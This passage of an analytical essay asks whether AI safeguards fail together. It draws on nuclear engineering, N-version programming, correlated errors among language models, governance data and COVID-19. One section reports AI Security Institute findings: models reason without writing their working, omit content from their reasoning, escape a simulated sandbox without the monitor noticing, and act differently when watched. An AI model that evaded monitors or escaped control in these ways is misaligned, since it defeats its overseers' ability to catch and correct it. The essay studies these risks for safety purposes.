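Engineers estimate these parameters from operating records where they can. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database for this, and its *CCF Parameter Estimations 2005* draws on common-cause failures at US commercial plants between 1980 and 2005. When there are too few records, engineers use checklists. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, they give a system points for precautions such as physical separation and differences in design, then convert the score into a β of between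 0.5 and 10 percent. The 10 percent in the example is at the high end of that range. The NRC also describes more detailed models, which can represent a cause that disables two of four generators and leaves the others running.

These values come from machines that work nearly all the time, and the effect of β depends heavily on how reliable the safeguards are. If two safeguards each fail half the time, a β of 10 percent raises the chance that both fail only from 25 percent to about 25.3 percent. Moderate correlation makes a one-in-a-million risk estimate that assumes independent failures far too low, but it changes little when the safeguards are poor to begin with. Because backups can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, joint failure can produce a P(doom) above 90 percent only if every backup has a failure rate above 90 percent.

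### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to prevent common-cause failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a system runs several versions at once and uses the majority result. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Much of the case for the method depended on the assumption that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

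Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

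Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed only about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for only one of the two angles at which they do. Students at both universities made the same errors, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of them. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program.

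They suggested two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, so even capable people make mistakes in the same places. Or programmers may also make many unrelated mistakes but catch most of them in testing, leaving the ones nobody thinks to look for. Neither explanation requires incompetence, and the programmers here were doing the job well, so correlated failure can't establish the incompetence premise by itself.

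Backups still reduced failures in the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for groups of three programs that vote, compared with about one in a million if failures had been independent. Voting thus made failure about 18 times rarer than with a single program, whereas independence would have made it more than 600 times rarer. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students complained that better development practices would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in the same paper that they had rejected independence only for one particular problem, and that a group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same result with 20 other programs.

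The same pattern appears when AI writes the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the company behind the agent did not eliminate the shared failures.

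Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures each. Voting could correct an error that only one member made, even if that member was the worst program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. But when two members made the same error, the group made it too.

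### When the backups are people

Unlike programs running side by side, people also influence each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

An added safeguard can introduce a common-mode error, which is a way for all the safeguards to fail together. For example, a new guard might be working for thieves and let them past everyone else. Suppose each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for thieves. A site with ten guards has about a 1 percent chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with a hundred has nearly a 10 percent chance. Sagan also described social shirking, in which each guard pays less attention because the others are there. Finally,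 managers may overcompensate by taking risks they would otherwise have avoided, because they feel well protected.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance and shouldn't be treated like spare parts. He thought the issue arises in virtually any system where someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. The misplaced trust that Soares sees between technical and policy people is close to shirking. An AI company might overcompensate by releasing a riskier model because it trusts its monitoring. However, Sagan's treatment is theoretical, and explains how extra guards can do harm without measuring how often they do.

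The Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 shows how one institutional cause can weaken several layers of protection. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, then a tsunami flooded emergency generators, seawater pumps and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. The water was the physical common cause, but the failure to prepare for it came earlier. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. The nuclear safety agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this and gave it no specific instructions to do so.

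The commission found the same deference elsewhere. Another regulatory body had told plant operators that they need not consider a total loss of power, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The safety agency had also failed to pass on emergency measures that US regulators required after 2001. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. Flood protection, backup power, emergency procedures and government inspection were nominally separate barriers, but all depended on regulators who were willing to overrule the industry. The commission concluded that the regulators had colluded with it.

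Even so, a weak regulator did not make disaster certain. The Onagawa plant was nearer the epicentre and answered to the same national authorities, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. Inquiries into disasters also tend to find links between failures because they start with cases where everything failed. They can't show how often plants with captured regulators avoid accidents, and failings in one industry don't establish whether incompetence is a general trait.

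### Seven ways to align an AI

Dung and Mai's comparison of seven alignment techniques is the closest thing in AI to an engineer's search for common causes of failure. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then used the research literature and their own reasoning to judge which techniques each condition threatens.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly. A variant uses an AI rater that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system in the hope that the system will end up better than the supervisor. The next two are less usual. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the activity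 inside a model that is associated with a concept such as honesty, and adjusts it.

The last two would mean building AI differently. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs to match what they all achieved together. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
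|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
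| Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three easy techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that already uses human feedback and adds the other two gains no protection against those five, although it may well fail less often for other reasons. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. They share only one weakness in the table, which is that both could fail if alignment training carries over badly. Dung and Mai see combining them as a large opportunity, but they know of no one who has built debate into a highly capable general system, and they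 don't know whether the two methods are compatible.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from the other safeguards, and they also cost the most money or reduce performance the most. Private companies in a race are unlikely to accept this, so competition tends to remove the backups that would fail at different times from the others. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

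They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and it is a careful first attempt, but its judgements are sometimes inconsistent. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as free of both. In the discussion they also count extreme capability as a way for Scientist AI to fail, but the table has a question mark there. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less distinctive.

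The choice of conditions also makes overlap likely, because Dung and Mai chose general conditions that could threaten many techniques and left out those peculiar to a single technique. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still seldom fail together. The table gives no probabilities for the conditions or for failure when they arise, so nobody can calculate a β from it. It also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and regulation, which are probably the layers that differ most from training methods.

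### Do different AI models make the same errors?

Researchers can measure overlapping failures directly when the safeguard is an AI model. Companies increasingly use models to rate, check and monitor other models, and a second model is a poor safeguard if it misses the same problems as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. Using better models may therefore reduce errors but increase the overlap among those that remain. The researchers also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less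 accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

Later studies found stronger overlap in models' errors on some tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

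One way to express such figures is to ask how many independent opinions a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. The equivalent figure for human judges was 5.8 on the same task and at least 4 on two related ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

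Correlations between pairs can still understate how often everything fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution when extrapolating from pairs of safeguards to the whole set.

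Shared errors matter less when any one model can raise an alarm than when the panel votes. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions. An alarm that sounds whenever any one monitor objects would use right answers that a majority vote overrides, but it would also produce many false alarms. A company that can investigate those false alarms therefore gets more from several similar monitors than the voting results suggest.

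These studies used exam questions, forecasts and judgements about language, and none measured whether AI monitors overlook the same sabotage. Some questions are also hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall in accuracy. Still, test makers choose how many hard questions to include, so a figure such as Chen's 5.2 percent does not apply to safeguards in use.

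### Rising capability as a common cause

Better AI can weaken several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai's table lists extreme or sudden progress as a threat to four techniques. The table leaves out monitoring, which newer evidence covers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before companies release them. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

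A monitor is usually another AI model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Reading the reasoning works best if the agent has to write in order to think. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

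AISI also tested monitors that see only actions. It asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected version, a pre-release copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

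AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, which makes tests before release less informative. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an earlier AISI overview from May 2026, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A single improvement in ability can weaken all three. An agent that can plan without writing leaves less for a monitor to read and less for an investigator to find later, and one that recognizes a test can also mislead the auditors.

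The newest model in AISI's tests, code-named Derwent, escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts, less often than Mythos, so newer models are not always harder to catch. The results depend on training choices as well as ability, and monitors may improve as models do. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

No institution had to be incompetent for these safeguards to weaken together. AISI warned in May that oversight was likely to erode, kept measuring, and published what it found. Soares could answer that competent institutions would not build or deploy systems faster than they can learn to monitor them. That is a fair criticism of the decision to go ahead, but it doesn't make incompetence the cause, because even a careful developer would see its safeguards weaken together. That developer would have to slow down or find a different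 kind of protection.

The two-world model leaves this out because it treats safeguards as independent once the level of competence is fixed. Suppose that in the competent world two backups each fail 5 percent of the time. Both fail in 0.25 percent of cases if they are independent, but in as many as 5 percent if rising capability defeats them together. Competence would then protect people less than the model implies. A generator's β can stay much the same for years, but the overlap between failures of AI safeguards may grow with each generation of models. A good record with today's systems is therefore weak evidence about the next generation.

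## Is institutional incompetence a single general trait?

The incompetence premise contains two claims. The first is that humanity's institutions perform far below the standard that advanced AI demands. The second is that the same weakness affects governments, companies and research groups, whatever problem they face. Soares needs the second claim because much of his evidence comes from outside AI. A botched pandemic response is evidence about AI policy only if governments that handle pandemics badly also tend to handle AI policy badly.

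### Why known problems go unfixed

The fullest theory behind the premise is in Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is about why societies leave problems unsolved when somebody already knows the answer. One of its main examples is the treatment of American babies who couldn't digest food and had to be fed through a drip. The standard formula contained soybean oil, which could damage their livers, and some died. A fish-oil formula already used in Europe appeared much safer, but for years most American hospitals couldn't readily get it.

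Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Sometimes decision-makers would gain little, or even lose, by doing what helps others. Sometimes they can't reliably get the information they need, even though others have it. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing only their own behaviour. He also warns that it is easy to guess the wrong cause. For example, one could say the babies died because parents don't really care about newborns, which would fit the scheme neatly.

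These causes don't require anyone to be stupid, and together they predict uneven performance more than general incompetence. Investors, for example, quickly correct a mispriced share because whoever notices it makes money. The book therefore supports Soares only as far as AI resembles the cases in which institutions do badly, and it does in some ways. An AI company collects the profits from moving fast while everyone shares the danger, its managers may be unable to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one, and a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival. But an official who delays a baby formula rarely loses their own child as a result, whereas the head of an AI company would die too if AI killed everyone. That gives company heads who believe the danger is real a strong reason to be careful.

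Soares expects people to be careless. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he predicted that the last stretch before catastrophe would be more like *Catch-22*, where everyone is fumbling, than *Saving Private Ryan*, where everyone dutifully carries out a clear mission. He imagines an AI that draws up plans to kill all humans, and developers who retrain it until the plans stop appearing, even though colleagues object that this hides the behaviour without removing it. In another scenario, a team knows its system is unsafe but deploys it because a foreign government has a copy and is using it even more recklessly.

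Carlsmith found the foreign-government scene easy to imagine. He thought the heads of AI companies would react far more strongly than Soares expects if they literally saw an AI planning to kill everyone. He suggested turning his disagreement with Soares about competence into specific predictions, such as this one. Readers of the exchange disagreed about how much competence mattered. One thought people's views on AI risk differ mainly over inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goals its developers are training it to have. Another thought optimism about global coordination was a much bigger factor, and that the optimists were badly wrong.

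### How one cause could reach every safeguard

Calling institutions incompetent describes a result without explaining how it spreads. One cause can weaken a law, a company's practices and a research programme together only if something connects them.

Shared incentives are the most obvious connection, because they can push many institutions in the wrong direction at once. If ministers want economic growth, companies want revenue and researchers want jobs at those companies, all of them will lean towards building sooner. Soares expects the people in charge to feel cornered and to face strong social and political pressure to persuade themselves that things look good. But a government can also change these incentives for many institutions at once, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

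Institutions can also share a mistaken belief. For example, everybody might wrongly think that an AI is safe once it has stopped writing dangerous plans. The regulator would put that test into its rules, the company would pass it, and researchers would measure their progress by it. They would all fail together, even if each did its job conscientiously, much as the student programmers made the same geometrical mistake in separate programs. Because the institutions share the belief, one convincing experiment might correct all of them.

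Finally, institutions may rely on the same people or the same information. A government without its own experts has to ask AI companies what their systems can do, and outside researchers often depend on the companies for access. If a company misjudges its model, those who rely on it make the same error. One of Japan's nuclear regulators relied on plant operators in this way when it asked them to write the justification for its own leniency. Paying for separate expertise would address this problem but would do little about bad incentives.

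Each of these connections could make AI safeguards fail together even if humanity has no general defect. They also limit what we can learn about AI from other fields. A government's record on masks may show how officials behave under political pressure, but it is little evidence of whether engineers share a false belief about retraining. Anyone who argues from COVID-19 to AI has to show that competence carries over from one task to another.

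### Are well-governed countries good at everything?

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators score more than 200 countries and territories on how people perceive six aspects of government: public accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption. If competence is general, countries that score well on one should score well on the others, and they do. ARIC, a research centre at Seoul National University, found that correlations between the six scores for 1996 to 2020 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. A single underlying score could account for 85 percent of the variation in all six.

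Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, concluded that the six indicators appear to measure the same broad concept. In an earlier working paper, *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology* (2008), they described each indicator as reflecting perceptions of the quality of governance in general. This is evidence for a general trait, but it may partly reflect how experts form their ratings, since an expert who admires a country's courts may also rate its civil service generously. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, the World Bank's guide to its revised method, also warn that many data sources feed into more than one indicator, which produces some correlation unrelated to real links between aspects of government.

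Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), who compiled the indicators, agreed with Langbein and Knack that the six are strongly correlated, but argued that the reason can't be inferred from the correlation alone. University graduates, for example, tend to earn more, but this could be because education teaches useful skills or because clever people both go to university and earn more. The correlation would look the same either way. Similarly, a lack of democratic accountability may allow corruption, or some general quality of government may produce both. This matters for AI because repairing one weakness will help elsewhere if it causes the others, but may leave them as bad as before if they all come from a deeper trait.

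The number of traits also depends on the data and the method. Drumm (2015), in *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air*, a Harvard bachelor's thesis, applied factor analysis to four indexes of state capability and found four underlying elements instead of one. Two of them were effectiveness at carrying out policy and responsiveness to what citizens want. An undergraduate thesis can't settle the question, but the indicators themselves show a similar split. In Brookings' *It's complicated*, Kaufmann points out that the emerging economies of East Asia do well on government effectiveness and badly on public accountability, while Latin America does the reverse. In China, Russia, Rwanda and Hungary, accountability has been very poor or has fallen sharply without a similar decline in some other areas. A government can therefore be good at carrying out its plans and bad at hearing that they are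 mistaken, which would be especially dangerous for AI.

### Did competence predict who survived COVID-19?

Pandemic death counts avoid some of the problems with perception-based measures because they record outcomes rather than opinions. The pandemic also gave almost every government the same new problem. In October 2019, shortly before it began, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries in its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

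In September 2020, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues reported in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* that neither measure was correlated with how fast countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) tracked the major EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early on, countries with higher preparedness scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per person (a correlation of −0.55).

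Part of the early puzzle came from how deaths were counted. Countries with good health systems find and report more of their deaths, and tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries 300 days after each one's first reported case. Higher preparedness scores seemed to go with more reported deaths. That relationship disappeared after a correction for missing data. After a further correction for age, higher scores went with fewer deaths, though the margin of error extended to zero effect.

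*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made similar corrections for 183 countries, using estimates of excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. These deaths had a correlation of −0.39 with preparedness and −0.60 with a general measure of government effectiveness. This is the best evidence for generality in these studies, because a broad rating of how well a government makes and carries out policy predicted deaths better than an index designed for the purpose. Even so, a correlation of −0.60 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation between countries unexplained.

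The result for preparedness is also fragile, since it vanished when Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Only the category that includes government effectiveness, inequality, infrastructure and public trust was still linked to fewer deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied infections and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries, and found no meaningful link between preparedness and either. Countries where people trusted each other and their government, and where there was less corruption, had fewer infections. The researchers estimated that, if the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 40 percent. That trust depends on citizens as well as on the skill of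 their officials.

Wealth explains some of the pattern too. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries, better-prepared ones had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. The fact that rich countries did better than poorer ones therefore doesn't help much in predicting which rich country will do well.

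These studies suggest that competence carries over moderately from one task to another. This carryover is weaker than Soares needs to argue that one trait decides whether nearly every safeguard works, but stronger than a forecaster assumes by treating the safeguards as independent.

### Many countries, one world

Comparisons between countries have a deeper limitation because they measure only relative performance. If pupils who are good at French are also good at German, the correlation between their marks in the two subjects stays the same when every mark drops by thirty points, so it can't show whether any of them would pass a harder exam. Similarly, government competence could be a single trait whether every country is well above the standard that AI requires or far below it.

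Such data cannot reveal a mistake that all countries make, because the mistake produces no differences between them. If every government wrongly believed that some kind of AI was safe, no ranking of governments would reveal it. Jang and colleagues' result also shows how a pattern across all countries can fade within a group of similar ones. The incompetence premise requires a further inference, from differences between governments to how a few particular governments perform across many tasks.

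AI differs from the pandemic in another way that favours the pessimists. A well-run country could protect its own people from COVID-19. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest age-adjusted death rates in Ledesma and colleagues' study, while the United States had the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. But if an American or Chinese company builds an AI that kills everyone, good government in New Zealand will not save New Zealanders. Kaufmann notes that the models of good governance are not the most powerful countries. In the data he reviewed, more than 35 countries scored above the United States on control of corruption. The competence of the governments that oversee the leading developers therefore matters more than the average competence of the world's governments or the competence of the best ones.

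### The same government in the same year

A comparison within one government avoids some of these problems. The American response to COVID-19 is the obvious case, since Soares relies on it. In his 2022 post, he accuses the federal government of banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment.

In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a COVID-19 test kit with a faulty component. Laboratories could have used their own tests, but emergency rules required authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not relax the requirement until the end of the month. Ledesma and colleagues cite mixed public messages, a different strategy in each state, and early rules that delayed testing to explain why the United States did so poorly despite being so well prepared.

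In May 2020 the same government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and buy vaccines. It backed six candidates that used three different technologies, and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. In December the FDA authorized the first two vaccines, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. But distribution was slower than planned. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, and reached only about three million.

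The FDA thus had a large part in both a notorious failure and a celebrated success within ten months, but the two efforts were organised differently. For several weeks American testing depended on a single kit because the rules kept most alternatives out, so one fault was enough to cripple it. The vaccine programme treated its candidates as backups for each other, so it could succeed even if several failed. It also gave companies a strong financial reason to hurry. A government can do much better without becoming any cleverer if it arranges a task so that one mistake isn't fatal. That lesson is more useful for AI than a verdict on whether Americans are competent.

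Soares could reply that the vaccine programme was an easy case. The deaths were visible every day, nearly everybody wanted a vaccine, and trials showed whether one worked. He could add that Moderna had designed its vaccine by mid-January, so even this success took eleven months. Whether that counts as competent depends on whether one compares it with earlier vaccines or with the fastest schedule physically possible. Two episodes chosen afterwards can't establish how often a government succeeds, but they do count against the strong version of the premise, in which a single trait determines how well a government does at everything it attempts.

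### Incompetence that would help

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith also objected that some of what people call incompetence would reduce the risk from AI. The public is often suspicious of technology that seems new, frightening or ethically strange, such as nuclear power and cloning, and small accidents can provoke a very strong backlash or intense regulation. He also expected long delays between the development of an AI system and its widespread use, mostly because of bureaucracy, regulatory hurdles, slow adoption and fear of new things rather than a sense of responsibility about alignment.

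This affects the probability calculation, because the proof that correlation helps survival assumed that more competence never makes any safeguard less likely to work. But if building AGI quickly is the danger, skill at building it quickly is harmful. A government that ran an Operation Warp Speed for AGI would be very competent, and on Soares's view it would bring human extinction closer. Humanity needs competence at caution, which a country may lack even if it is good at building technology quickly.

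Helpful incompetence is an unreliable safeguard, though. Soares expects AI to bring large, obvious benefits and to have enormous business interests behind it. Cloning never had that kind of support. Clumsy rules may also delay useful medical software while leaving private research untouched. Bureaucratic delays in using a finished system would not protect anyone from an AI that escaped during development. Carlsmith's examples weaken the inference from "institutions are foolish" to "institutions will fail at this", but they don't show that the foolishness will help.

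Soares has a partial answer to Carlsmith's point that institutions don't determine how hard alignment is. He thinks alignment can be fatal without being extraordinarily hard, as long as it takes longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable AGI and the moment somebody deploys a dangerous one. If alignment takes two years, a team with a six-month lead will fail, but a team with a three-year lead might succeed, and institutions help determine how long a lead the team gets. Institutions matter less at the extremes. If alignment takes two weeks, a badly run world may still manage it, and if it takes fifty years, only a very long halt would be enough.

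### Correlation in the world and in our uncertainty

Carlsmith's point shows that "correlated" can mean two things. Safeguards can be correlated because something in the world links them, as when rivalry between countries weakens both a treaty and a company's caution. A forecaster's estimates can also be correlated without any such link. If Yudkowsky proves right about institutions, for example, it is reasonable to trust him somewhat more about alignment, even though neither fact influences the other.

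A forecaster might give equal weight to the pessimists' picture and a rival one. The pessimists put the chance that alignment is hard at 90 percent, and the chance that governments respond badly also at 90 percent. In the rival picture both chances are 30 percent. The two are independent within each picture. The forecaster then puts each at 60 percent overall, but the chance of both is 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²), compared with 36 percent if the two were independent overall.

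If the forecaster learns that governments are responding badly, the weight on the pessimists' picture rises to 75 percent, and so does the chance that alignment is hard. If the forecaster instead learns that they are responding well, the chance that alignment is hard falls to 37.5 percent. But if campaigners bring about a good response through luck unrelated to which picture is right, that chance stays at 60 percent, because changing the government's response does not change how hard alignment is.

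Both kinds of correlation belong in a P(doom), since the chain rule applies to whatever a person is unsure about. Carlsmith's objection therefore doesn't make it safe to multiply the separate probabilities. But the two kinds require different evidence and different plans. If weak institutions cause most of the failures, better institutions would make those failures less likely. If the estimates are correlated mainly because one group of thinkers made them all, better institutions may do much less. Forecasters should then ask how far that group's judgement carries over from one subject to another, since someone can be right about pandemic policy without knowing how neural networks acquire goals.

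The reviewers of Carlsmith's report showed this second pattern, since those most worried about alignment also tended to expect failures to end in disempowerment. Soares's argument mixes the two patterns. General competence would be a real cause of success in many places, but his list also includes technical conditions, such as whether alignment research can proceed in parallel, that depend partly on the nature of the problem. A sudden improvement in government would not change the nature of the problem. The COVID-19 record bears on those conditions only indirectly, by making the pessimists' general outlook a little more credible.

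## When one AI safeguard fails, do the others get better or worse?

If a safeguard fails and humanity survives, the failure is evidence that humanity is less competent than it seemed, which is a reason to expect other safeguards to fail too. But it may also frighten people into strengthening the others.

In the model with a competent and an incompetent world, a failure is only evidence of incompetence, and the model leaves out any improvement that fear might prompt. One failure lowers the next safeguard's chance of working from 50 to 23 percent. To cancel that out, fear would have to raise each remaining safeguard's chance of working in the incompetent world from 20 to about 48 percent. People also have to survive a failure to learn from it. If a safeguard is strictly required, its failure is fatal. A warning shot can help only if a backup catches the failure or the AI is too weak to do lasting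 harm.

### Would people heed a warning?

Soares expects little from warning shots, partly because he thinks there will be few of them. One of Carlsmith's premises is that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage before the problem grows into a full loss of human power. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares replied that few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. He offered what he called a bad analogy, that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless when a million hours by fourteen-year-olds is not. He said AI development could cross the corresponding gap in a weekend. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was already thinking of linking the trillion-dollar damage and the full loss of power more closely in his estimates.

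Soares also predicted that society would waste any warning it got. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He invited readers to bet on whether the world would stop gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and whether anyone would build and maintain the machinery to produce vaccines quickly. His own bet was "lol no". He thought gain-of-function research had dubious benefits, huge risks and only a handful of academics in favour. If civilization couldn't ban that, he saw no reason to expect it to restrain AI, which has enormous business interests behind it. After an AI warning shot, he thought, people would find it easy to say that the system had made its mistake only because it was too stupid.

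Carlsmith found the gain-of-function comparison fairly compelling, but countered with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters than the pandemic. He also imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and releases a bioweapon, killing 50 million people before governments stop it by turning off the entire internet. He could readily picture research bans afterward, and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought events were unlikely to fall in so narrow a range. He thinks a survivable disaster is less likely the more persuasive it would be.

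The nuclear record gives Carlsmith some support. Within a year of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators had founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum and closed its reactors. But American utilities had begun cancelling reactors years before Three Mile Island because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. France kept building reactors, and the undamaged ones at Chernobyl kept running, the last of them until 2000. An uneven reaction like this still prevents some reactor accidents, but it would do much less to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a single country that carried on could cause one that affects everyone.

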